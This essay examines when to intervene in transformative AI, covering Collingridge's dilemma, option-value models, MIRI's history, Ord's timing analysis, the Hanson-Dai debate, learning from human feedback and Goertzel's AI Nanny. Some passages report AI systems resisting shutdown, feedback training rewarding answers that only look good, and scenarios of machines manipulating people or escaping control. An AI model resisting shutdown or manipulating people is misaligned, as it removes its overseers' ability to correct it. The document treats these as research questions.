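# When to Intervene in the Course of Transformative AI: Acting Too Early and Acting Too Late

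## Why the right time to act is hard to know

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when it will arrive, and people who study the question call their estimates of the remaining time "timelines". Since about 2000, researchers, companies, campaigners and lawmakers have tried to intervene, which means deliberately trying to hasten, delay or redirect its arrival. Choosing when to intervene is hard because people who begin early know little about what they hope to change, but if they wait too long, they may be unable to make much difference.

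The Singularity is an older name for the period in which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an "essential singularity" that human history seemed to be approaching, and in 1983 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge applied the word to the creation of minds greater than our own. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter of a futurist book comparing rival usages, defines it as a radical break in history that is caused by AIs more intelligent than humans in every respect, lasts a decade at most, and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee.

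Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if there is an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assume, but do not argue, that early superintelligent machines would build better ones and that economic growth would rise by several orders of magnitude.

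Their paper also explains why some people want to hasten the arrival of transformative AI and others want to delay it. Those who want to hasten it can point to cures and longer lives that people now living will miss if progress is slow. Those who want to delay it can point to races in which developers cut safety work and refuse to wait for tests because each hopes to be first. Redirecting AI means changing what arrives without changing when, for instance through research into methods of control. A single measure can both redirect AI and delay it, as a rule that adds a year of testing would.

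Planners can't count back from the arrival of transformative AI because nobody knows when it will arrive. Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*, which predates current AI, uses a thought experiment to show why. Suppose everyone agrees that AI lacks seven human abilities, and a team has a credible plan for supplying one of them. The plan may fail because the ability is harder than it looked, succeed and leave six to go, or supply several at once because the abilities depended on each other more than anyone realised. All three outcomes are plausible beforehand, so the number of missing abilities is a poor guide to how far off transformative AI is. The chapter concludes that there is no time to lose, because AI could arrive early and the world takes years to adopt new principles. This is a good reason to consider the harm of delay, but it leaves out the harm that acting too early can do.

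### Too early and too late

An early project can address the wrong problem. A group that expects the danger to come from military robots might spend ten years on a weapons treaty, then find that the trouble comes from software doing office work. An early project can also address the right problem with the wrong method. According to Transpolitica, neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of simple connected units) were a fringe pursuit within AI before 2012, and afterwards they took over the field. A safety method devised in 2005 for hand-written logical programs might have been sound but not applicable to any machine built later.

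People who warn of a danger that doesn't appear when expected also lose credibility, so fewer people listen to their next warning, even if the danger was real and only slow to develop. Rules made early can be wrong and still remain in force. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, mention the case of lead, where the findings of the leading scientific authority of the 1930s came to determine an incorrect limit for safe exposure. Even a pause can come too early if it leaves an overhang, which is a buildup of unused computing power or ideas that allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends.

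Acting late brings its own problems. By the time a harm is plain, firms have invested, customers have rearranged their work and officials have careers that depend on the existing arrangement, so reformers face entrenched interests. Reformers may also lack time for work with great serial depth, meaning many steps that people must do in order and that extra staff or money does little to speed up. For example, inspectors cannot train on a standard until somebody has written it, and nobody can write a good one before trying drafts on real systems. Finally, people may lose control of AI before they act. Transpolitica says it will probably be too late to react once superintelligence exists. The point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to reduce AI risk, could come even earlier.

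### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy, connected the failures of acting too early and acting too late in a single argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it, but they know too little about its social harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control is "costly and slow". The philosopher Marvin Croy retells Collingridge's example of the motor car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 anyone could have changed the design and use of cars with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen polluted air or the problem of lead in petrol. Today everyone can see these effects, but changing them is very hard. Collingridge called the 1908 position the prediction horn of a dilemma and the present position the control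 horn.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that a technology's effects become evident only when people have turned it into products, deployed it widely and built it into economic life. Those same steps make the technology hard to change. More study in advance can therefore soften the dilemma but seldom removes it.

Collingridge used the term "entrenchment" for the way other technologies adapt to an existing one until changing it means changing them all. Genus and Stirling draw further obstacles from his work. Competition between firms or nations can lead everyone to perfect one design and nobody to explore the alternatives. Experts employed by large organisations tend to be optimistic about those organisations' projects. Scale is another obstacle, which Collingridge studied in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes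 and the American space shuttle. He looked for long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Projects with these features may be cheap to run but very expensive if they turn out to be mistakes. The data centres behind the largest AI models have all four features.

His remedy was to stop relying on prediction and to prefer decisions that people can correct. He called a decision corrigible if those who made it can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only small damage that they can soon repair. He considered this advice equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping options open. In practice, it favours many small units over a few large ones, and low fixed costs wherever nobody knows what a reversal would cost. It also means monitoring a technology for as long as it is in use.

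Croy objected that corrigibility is expensive and that its cost is hardest to estimate early on, when Collingridge wanted people to choose it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from petrol cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Even a cautious choice closes some options as it opens others, and without foresight nobody can tell which will matter. When time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible route may be the reasonable choice. Croy's own solution was to treat foresight as a matter of degree, rather than assume total ignorance followed by useless knowledge. People could say far more about the electric car in 1990 than about the petrol car in 1908. While foresight is scarce, a sensible developer pursues several paths and makes sure that some of them are corrigible.

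This seems right as a correction of Collingridge's strict view, which might end the development of new technologies if anyone applied it in full, as Liebert and Schmidt observe in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010). They also note that he was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, so the dilemma describes the trade-off without specifying when to act. AI adds a further difficulty, because a mistake can be corrected only if someone is still able to correct it, and people who fear losing control of superintelligence doubt that anyone will be.

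### Maxwell's singular points

A century earlier, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described a related difficulty in his *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will* (1873). He called a system stable if a tiny change in its present state makes only a tiny difference to its future, and unstable if such a change can make a large difference within a finite time. People who know an unstable system's present state only approximately cannot predict what it will do.

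Maxwell went on to describe singular points, where an influence too small to measure can have results of the greatest importance. His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, the spark that starts a forest fire and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". Each involves stored energy, and the size of the result is not in fixed proportion to the effort that releases the energy. Complex things have more singular points than simple ones. Maxwell thought that all great results of human effort depend on using these states when they occur.

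Together, these remarks imply that people have the most influence over events when they are least able to predict the results, which makes it hard to choose when to act. The arrival of superintelligence would be a singular point on almost any account, and Transpolitica uses Maxwell's essay to argue for acting while people can still influence events.

People can sometimes influence an outcome even when they can't predict what would happen without them. A walker on a ridge cannot predict which way a loose stone will fall, but he can kick it to the left. Chemists in Maxwell's day could not predict when guncotton, an explosive, would go off by itself, but they worked to find a kind that had never yet exploded in certain circumstances, even with slight irregularities in its manufacture and storage. Each person has less influence when many are acting at once, which is the more likely situation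 with AI. Maxwell also held that singular points are isolated and make up very little of ordinary life, so a person who treats every year as decisive will usually be mistaken. He warned that "the ill-timed admonition hardens the heart", meaning that advice given at the wrong time can make people less willing to accept it.

### Option value

In the 1970s, economists studied a simpler form of this problem, in which they could calculate the benefit of waiting. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. The owner can build now, which is irreversible, or leave the land alone and decide again later. Nobody yet knows what the land will be worth in the later period if it is developed (D) or left wild (F), but the owner will find out before the second decision.

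Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the comparison in its simplest form. An owner who waits can look at the true values and take the larger, and so expects E[max(D, F)], where E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be the case. An owner who ignores the coming information works out the two averages today and settles for the larger of them. The difference is the option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known:

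option value = E[max(D, F)] − max(E[D], E[F])

The gain from choosing a use after seeing the values, rather than beforehand, can never be negative, because the later choice is at least as good in every possible case. This gain does not depend on any dislike of risk. It has to be weighed against the first period of income from building now, which an owner who waits gives up.

The economist Claude Henry reached the same result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions more often than they should, which he called the irreversibility effect.

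Postponing a decision has option value only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Fisher stresses the chance to learn. Waiting is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and is still free to act on it. A government that postpones a decision about AI for five years and studies nothing in that time gains no option value.

Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, can favour either early action or delay, depending on which act is irreversible. If launching a superintelligence is irreversible, option value counts against the launch and so favours early action to prevent it. It favours delaying a policy if the policy itself is irreversible, such as a law that no parliament will repeal or a costly institution that cannot be put to another use. Usually both kinds of irreversibility are present. The economist Charles Sims, writing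 about environmental policy, reports that sunk costs and political inflexibility often weigh more than irreversible damage, though he later re-examined the question for cases with an avoidable tipping point. His finding comes from models of environmental harm, and anyone applying it to AI should first consider how bad the damage from delaying policy would be.

### A worked example

A hypothetical intervention costs c and guards against a danger that is real with probability p. It brings a benefit B if the danger is real and nothing otherwise, so acting now is worth pB − c.

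Waiting reveals whether the danger is real, but the chance to act survives the wait only with probability w. Someone who waits pays c only if the danger is real and the chance has survived, so waiting is worth wp(B − c). When acting now is worth something, waiting is the better choice if

w > (pB − c) / (p(B − c)).

Suppose B = 100 and c = 40. When p is below 0.4, acting now loses money on average, so waiting is better whatever the chance of still being able to act later. When p is above 0.4, waiting is better only if that chance exceeds a threshold.

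| Probability that the danger is real | Value of acting now | Value of waiting if the chance is sure to survive | Threshold for w if waiting reveals the whole truth | Threshold for w if waiting gives a signal that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 36 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 48 | 0.83 | 1 (never wait) |
| 0.9 | 50 | 54 | 0.93 | 1 (never wait) |

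Waiting is less valuable when the danger is more likely to be real. If the probability that it is real, p, is 0.6, a person should wait if the opportunity to act is more than 56% likely to remain. At p = 0.9, it must be more than 93% likely to remain. The threshold rises because waiting saves only the cost, c, of an unnecessary intervention, which on average is c(1 − p). This saving is 16 at p = 0.6, which is the option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense, and 4 at p = 0.9.

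The calculation can include both kinds of irreversibility. Irreversible harm lowers w, and an irreversible policy raises the loss from a mistaken intervention above c. If an unnecessary law does an additional 20 units of lasting damage, the value of acting now at p = 0.6 falls from 20 to 12, and the threshold falls from 0.56 to 0.33.

It is optimistic to assume that waiting reveals the whole truth. Suppose instead that it provides only test results, which are right four times in five whether the danger is real or not. At p = 0.6, someone who acts only on a bad result will miss a fifth of the real dangers and sometimes act on a false alarm. Waiting is then worth at most 25.6, and the threshold rises to 0.78. At p = 0.9, the danger is still 69% likely to be real even after a reassuring result. That is well above the break-even figure of 40%, so a sensible person would act whatever the result.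 The tests are therefore worth nothing in this case, and waiting for them only risks losing the chance to act.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whatever the owner does, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call "independent learning". Much of what people want to know about AI policy may not arrive just by waiting. If they can learn whether a rule works only by trying it, waiting is worth just w(pB − c), which is never more than the value of acting now when acting now is worthwhile. A small, reversible trial is then better than either a full commitment or a delay.

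Finally, people can partly control w, the likelihood that the chance to act survives. If p is 0.6 and w is 50%, waiting is worth 18 and acting now is worth 20. Preparations such as training inspectors or drafting a law without passing it might raise w to 80%. Waiting would then be worth 28.8, so the preparations are worth making if the resources they require are valued at no more than 8.8. This calculation puts a number on Collingridge's advice to keep options open. Croy's objection applies here too, because the calculation depends on estimates of p and w, which are guesses in the early years.

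## Safety research begun decades ahead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Its staff spent most of two decades studying how to control machines that nobody yet knew how to build, so its history is good evidence of what very early safety research achieves.

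### From hastening AI to making it safe

The founders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute first wanted to make the Singularity happen sooner. Yudkowsky, who was twenty and largely self-taught, expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out for itself what was right and act on it. On that assumption, every year of delay meant deaths that the machine could have prevented. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's declared purpose on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for a machine benevolent towards people.

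According to an older encyclopaedia entry, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute began as an attempt to accelerate AI and turned to its risks in 2005. The tax forms suggest a more gradual change, since the stated purpose included friendliness from the start and its wording stayed the same until 2007. In later essays, Yudkowsky recalled changing his mind in steps during the early 2000s. He came to think that intelligence does not guarantee good aims, and that an extremely capable machine could pursue a goal worthless to people. If so, speeding up the creation of such a machine before learning how to give it good aims would only hasten a disaster. By June 2010, the charity evaluator GiveWell had received several requests for its opinion of the institute. Its *Singularity Summit* (2010), from that month, described the institute's mission as lowering the risks of AI that far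 exceeds human abilities.

This reversal was easy because the institute was small and had built nothing dangerous. Its founders could discover their mistake and correct it, as Collingridge recommended. They would not have had that chance if they had been able to carry out their original plan quickly.

### Mathematics for machines nobody had built

In the early 2010s MIRI settled on a mathematical research programme, which its staff later called highly reliable agent design. An agent here is a system that chooses actions to pursue goals. The researchers thought people should understand what it would mean for a very capable agent to reason and choose well before anyone produced one by trial and error.

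One of their problems concerned mathematical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who immediately sees everything that follows from what they know, but a real machine has limited time and must guess at statements it has not yet proved. In 2016 MIRI's researchers published a solution that works like a market, in which each mathematical statement is a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price is the machine's probability. Their algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited stake. It was a real theoretical advance, but the algorithm is far too slow for any practical problem.

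Another problem was how a machine could trust a more capable successor whose reasoning it could not check line by line. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle because it shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The researchers also studied how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice, and how to build an agent that lets people switch it off. They called this last property corrigibility, using the word differently from Collingridge. The obvious designs failed because they gave the machine a reason either to stop people from pressing the off switch or to make them press it.

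These questions seemed suitable for early work because the answers would hold whatever hardware or programming language came later. They also looked deep enough to need many years. Starting early was a bet that whoever built AGI would understand its reasoning well enough to build the theory into it. Engineers make large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, by training a neural network to predict enormous quantities of text. The model's reasoning emerges from this training rather than being written by the engineers, who only partly understand it. The mathematics remains valid, but it has had almost no use in training these models.

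Some people doubted the programme while it was under way. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who assessed AI safety work for the foundation Open Philanthropy, was roughly 75% confident that other research looked more promising, especially attempts to have machines learn from humans how to reason. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on AI safety since the 2000s, suspected that this newer approach looked better only because fewer people had examined it. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. His warning applies to any comparison of young research programmes, since critics have had more time to find objections to the older one.

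MIRI's own verdict was harsher than Dewey's. In 2017 it had started a separate set of projects, and it kept most of the results private. In December 2020 it told supporters that this effort had largely failed, in that neither Yudkowsky nor Nate Soares, then its executive director, had enough hope in it to keep it as the main work. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI judged that alignment research, the effort to give AI the aims its makers intend, was very unlikely to succeed in time. It put policy and public communication ahead of research and sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more capable than humans. Its timelines had also become short. According to *The Problem*, its August 2025 summary of its position, MIRI's staff would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

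An institute founded to hasten superintelligence later asked governments to prevent it. Its leaders believe the problem was too hard to solve in the time left, which would mean that research started too late or with too few people. A critic could answer that it started too early, before anyone knew what kind of machine would need controlling. The record fits both explanations, because a theory can address a real problem and still take a form that the people who eventually build the machines cannot use. At least one idea outlived the programme, since researchers now test language models for resistance to being switched off, though with experiments rather than proofs.

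### Ord on when an hour of work is worth most

In July 2014, while MIRI was recruiting mathematicians, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a short analysis of the order in which people should do such work. It considers efforts over several decades to prevent human extinction and comparable catastrophes.

He began with nearsightedness, his term for our difficulty in seeing distant problems clearly. Suppose a researcher spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may then find that the greatest danger was something other than AI, or a different part of AI. She may also find that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but by starting so early she exposed herself needlessly to bad luck. Other things being equal,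 an hour of work is therefore worth more the later it is done.

Ord then gave reasons to do some work early. One is course setting, because a movement that is training the wrong specialists loses less if someone notices in the second year than in the twentieth. Another is self-improvement, by which he meant lasting gains that need little upkeep, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. Making these gains early leaves more time to benefit from them.

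Growth is another reason to start early, since people can use labour now to obtain more labour later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruitment can do better, because recruits find further recruits. Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement might well yield a hundred hours later. He did not recommend the fastest possible growth, because it could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

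Ord's last reason for starting early was serial depth, meaning that deep research may have to be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. He was least sure of this one. The examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most, so he could not tell how many years ahead of a danger the research should begin.

He concluded that people should begin with course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most direct research until the danger is nearer. General resources such as money, influence and committed supporters are least affected by nearsightedness, because people can later use them for whatever turns out to matter. The best career advice might therefore change over the decades, from building the movement to gathering flexible resources and finally to technical work. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a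 tenth of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction was worth ten times as much. These were rough judgements, and he hoped others would build quantitative models.

Ord allowed for exceptions because early research can show whether a risk is credible, attract academics to the field, and give a movement something to raise money for. He counted these as effects on direction and growth, so they were consistent with his argument.

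Ord's figures depend heavily on when AI arrives. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading AI researchers. He took this to mean that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. The table shows how many hours of labour one hour grows into at a steady compound rate. The 3% rate is typical of investments, and the higher rates correspond to the double-digit growth that Ord thought a young movement could achieve.

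| Growth per year | After 8 years | After 12 years | After 25 years | After 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.3 hours | 1.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10% | 2.1 hours | 3.1 hours | 11 hours | 28 hours |
| 20% | 4.3 hours | 8.9 hours | 95 hours | 591 hours |

A tenfold return takes 25 years at 10% annual growth, and a hundredfold return takes slightly more than 25 years at 20%. The hundredfold return is unrealistic, since Ord expected growth to level off once a movement had reached the people easiest to interest. A plan that relies on compounding also loses most of its advantage if AI comes early. Even at 20% growth, an hour of work would have turned into only about four hours by the time ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public, eight years after Ord's essay.

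The survey gave a reason to prepare for AI arriving early. A median of 2040 means that half the probability lies before 2040, and work planned for 2035 is useless if AI arrives in 2030. If research now is worth a tenth of the same research later, waiting is still the better choice whenever the chance of having time later exceeds 10%. That condition is easy to meet for a task that takes two years, but much harder for a chain of discoveries that takes twenty, because twenty years must still remain after the wait.

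### Hanson and Dai on urgency

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought most of this work could wait. He and Yudkowsky had debated the matter years earlier on a blog they shared. In August 2017 he wrote that the main reason for society to worry about AI risk so soon was still "foom", a local intelligence explosion in which one AI with a small team behind it overtakes the rest of the world within hours or months. Hanson considered this unlikely, and if AI grew more gradually, he expected law, competition and social norms to restrain a rogue system much as they restrain a rogue company.

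Dai drafted his answer that month and published it in 2019 as *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. He gave four reasons that do not depend on foom. Human property rights may not survive a large gap in ability between people and machines. Safe aims and strong controls may be so costly to design and run that safe systems never catch up with unsafe ones already in use. Even if property rights hold, AIs may take over most of the economy in a short time by human standards. Soon after AIs reach human level, superintelligent ones may become able to manipulate people's beliefs and values, and people whose property is secure may still be unable to protect themselves from this.

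In the discussion that followed, Hanson argued that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, and seldom on time itself. He added that money saved today grows, and that those who spend it later will know more. He thought AGI "isn't remotely close" and proposed that a few people follow the subject and tell everyone else when they saw signs of it. He gave little weight to requests for more, because researchers in most fields want more money for their own.

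Dai conceded that he knew of no really good argument for AGI within the next few decades. He thought the work was urgent because it was difficult. The safest approaches seemed to depend on hard philosophical problems that might take a century to solve even if people started at once, so a clear ten-year warning would come far too late. He also doubted that anyone could save up research as Hanson proposed. A researcher who avoids the subject today does not cause an additional researcher to appear later. A donor who saves money will find plenty of other money available once the danger is obvious, but still too few people able to use it.

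*All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies* collects Hanson's remarks from the same forum, including his response. He wrote that there was nothing to discuss if nobody could move money or talent from one use to another. He doubted that philosophy would help much and expected the useful work to begin once people could see what form the systems actually took. Dai asked why the philosophical work could not complement the practical work. The two also disagreed about a forecast by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who gave a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called such numbers crazy and said he would happily bet against them. Dai declined to defend them and asked what probability would be high enough to justify substantial work.

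Other participants turned to serial depth, which Ord had left unsettled. One compared the problem to inventing general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that even fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times sooner. Another guessed that a software project's output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, a team of 1,000 works only three times as fast as a team of 10, so a task that takes the smaller team thirty years would still take the larger one ten. The same commenter made an exception for problems that need only one breakthrough, if a small team could make it, because each additional independent team adds a chance of success. Hanson's plan to wait and then spend heavily suits problems of that kind, but it fails if each discovery has to build on the one before, as Dai's philosophical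 problems might require.

Hanson gave his fullest case for waiting in September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He argued that they could have done nothing useful and would have been crazy to found a field of study to try. He thought that people should build up a field shortly before they need it, and that human-level AI was at least a century away. He also feared that constant early warnings would use up the public's trust before the problem became acute.

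His view of how innovation happens supported this long estimate. He called progress lumpy if it comes in a few large jumps. If progress were as lumpy as possible and the average wait were two centuries, AI would have a 1-in-200 chance of arriving each year, which he agreed justified some early effort. But most innovation consists of many small improvements. He therefore expected the arrival time to vary much less around its average, and he expected people to see trouble while they could still respond.

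Hanson was right that much useful work became possible only when researchers had real systems to examine, but his timescale of a century looks far less defensible. Anyone who followed his advice in 2019 would have had only three years before chatbots reached the public, which is little time to train researchers from nothing. In his favour, some people within the field also doubted foom. The Alignment Newsletter reported that four researchers interviewed by AI Impacts, including the newsletter's own author, all thought sudden jumps unlikely and expected people to solve AI safety "by default", without an unusual additional effort.

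The disagreement about warning time continued in June 2022, when Hanson restated his position in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* and complained that advocates had far more resources than sceptics and had stopped engaging with him. He asked the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had written a scenario of AI progress up to 2026, why anyone should prepare for the events in it. Kokotajlo answered that the catastrophe would probably follow in 2027 or 2028, after his story stopped. In his scenario, someone who waited for visible harm would have almost no time left. Hanson's more durable objection was that an early date does not by itself justify acting now, because there must also be something useful to do that is better than investing the money.

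### Learning from human feedback

Christiano found something useful to do in 2017. With colleagues at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, he developed a way to train a machine towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot write down. In their experiments, a person watched two short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. The researchers then trained a neural network, the reward model, to predict such choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores that the reward model gives to clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

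P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The team adjusted the scores to fit the human choices, then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the robot to earn a high score. The simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, without anyone writing a formula for a good backflip.

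OpenAI later applied the method to language models by having people rank written answers instead of clips. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but had no such training. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year, and the method became a standard part of training chatbots.

This early work carried over from simulated robots to language models because it assumed little about the system being trained. It needed only behaviour that people could compare and a system that could learn from a score. Christiano's team also had working neural networks to experiment on, which MIRI's founders lacked in 2000. The team began about five years before the method came into wide use, which left time to develop it, and systems of the right general kind already existed to test it on.

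Critics charge that learning from human feedback also sped up AI. Models that merely continue a text are hard to sell, and the method made them follow instructions, which turned them into products. Successful products bring investment and competition. Christiano replied in 2023 that the effect on timelines was probably small, because the method was simple and companies would soon have found it or something similar. He added that withholding it would have created an overhang, since people would have underestimated what the models could do until someone released that ability all at once. This is a reasonable defence, but if companies would soon have found the method anyway, its early discovery also did less for safety, which is one of the ways Ord said early research could lose its value. The method also offers little protection where people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, because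 it rewards answers that look good to them.

### Ord's advice in hindsight

MIRI's mathematical work supports Ord's low estimate of the value of specific research done far ahead. Learning from human feedback is an exception he would probably have accepted, because it gave safety researchers credibility and a place inside the leading companies, which helped the field grow.

Growing a movement turned out to have a drawback that Ord did not list, which is that recruits do not always use their skills as the recruiters hoped. MIRI had been building a movement for years through its writings and its Singularity Summits, whose audience included people who wanted AI sooner. *The Singularity Wars*, a short history of the movement, notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the driving force behind the much more optimistic Singularity University, was also active in MIRI. The founders of DeepMind met Peter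 Thiel, their first major investor, through the 2010 summit. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote, perhaps teasingly, that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by interesting many of its builders in the subject. Money and influence are flexible, as Ord said, but this also means that people can use them for the opposite purpose.

Ord also expected later researchers to have better tools. The most powerful tool would be AI itself, and some people hope to build an AI that can do safety research before anyone builds a dangerous one. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* disputes this plan, arguing that AGI will not arrive at a single moment, so there will be no clear interval in which AI scientists could finish the research. If that interval is short or missing, Ord's case for postponing research is weaker. Bostrom's 2026 model gives more weight to research on finished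 systems.

The first people to reply to his essay, in July 2014, argued for more direct work. One reader argued that a movement needs something to gather around, and that people who only talk about research attract others who like to talk about it. People also learn things from concrete work that they cannot learn from planning, and a movement that postpones its work may disband before it begins. The same reader thought that talent should count, so an excellent AI researcher should do research whatever the decade.

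Another reader pointed out that if AI might come in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research would happen more than 20 years from now, then early research is most valuable if AI comes soon. Somebody objected that early researchers solve the easy problems and leave harder ones for later researchers, which cancels much of the gain. The objection is weaker if early results draw more people into the field, as learning from human feedback did.

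Toby Tremlett revived the essay in January 2026 on the forum of Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. He invited members to vote on whether, since 2014, they should have put more resources into community growth at the expense of research. A member who writes as Mjreard leaned towards growth. He hesitated to criticise what he considered a clear success, but thought the movement still lacked the talent and power needed to tackle large problems, and had several times taken people and energy away from projects that were helping it grow. Ulf Graf suggested learning from the School for Moral Ambition, which had persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre said her answer depended largely on timelines, because she thought people who expect dangerous AI soon had more influence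 on the discussion than their view deserved.

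## Goertzel's AI Nanny: delaying the Singularity until it is understood

MIRI's researchers and Ord considered how to use the years before transformative AI arrives. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Ben Goertzel asked whether people could extend that period. Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran two software companies, proposed building a machine more intelligent than people and giving it the power to watch and control the whole world. It would delay the Singularity while people worked out what kind they wanted and how to bring it about. He chose the name because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

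Goertzel arrived at the AI Nanny by rejecting the alternatives. Kurzweil wanted people to give up only the most dangerous lines of research, but Goertzel thought regulators were too slow to enforce this. The technologist Bill Joy wanted a much broader halt, but Goertzel expected that if the United States stopped, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than follow its example. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI seemed to him to need astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science.

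Goertzel's argument rests on four factual claims and a value judgement. He claims that nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology, and that as it advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill, and people become less able to monitor dangerous work around the world. He also claims that a Nanny is much easier to build than a machine that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. Finally, he judges that a permanent or very long restraint on new technology would be bad.

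Goertzel presented the idea in an academic paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the likeliest reason is a "motivational defeater", meaning that people or human-level AIs abandon the effort to build far more capable machines. Goertzel offered the Nanny as one plausible way for this to happen. He added that people might also build a Nanny to prevent the Singularity for ever, though his earlier value judgement weighs against doing so.

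### The design

Both versions describe a machine only mildly superhuman, though Goertzel suggested that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes, which is a generous use of "mildly". It would have access to surveillance systems everywhere and control of a huge number of robots, as well as connections to factories, buildings and self-driving cars. It would choose whatever actions it calculated would best serve an explicit set of goals, which would include:

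- a strong inhibition against changing those goals
- a strong inhibition against changing its own intelligence rapidly
- a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a duty to help end disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary goods
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its other work
- a strong inhibition against actions whose results most people would firmly oppose if they knew of them beforehand
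- openness to thoughtful people who suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel called the AI Nanny a sketch of a class of systems rather than a specification, and he admitted that its 200-year term was arbitrary. If people learned how to build a safe superintelligence after only 20 years, he wrote, they would have to wait another 180 but would live comfortably in the meantime. If 200 years were not enough, they could launch the Nanny again, perhaps with a better rule for ending its term.

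Goertzel recommended the plan without enthusiasm. He described himself as a rebel who hates bosses and compared the Nanny to government, which he found offensive but necessary. He issued a "call to brains" rather than a call to arms, asking other people to analyse the idea and look for better ones.

A few months later, Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, advised developing advanced AGI sooner rather than later, before better infrastructure let developers who cared little about ethics build it by brute force. This advice is compatible with the Nanny plan, because a Nanny is itself an AGI and its builders have to finish before anyone else does. People who want to delay the Singularity this way must therefore hasten AGI first. Goertzel thought an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project might produce a Nanny in a couple of decades. One of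 his readers objected that somebody else would probably build an AGI in the meantime.

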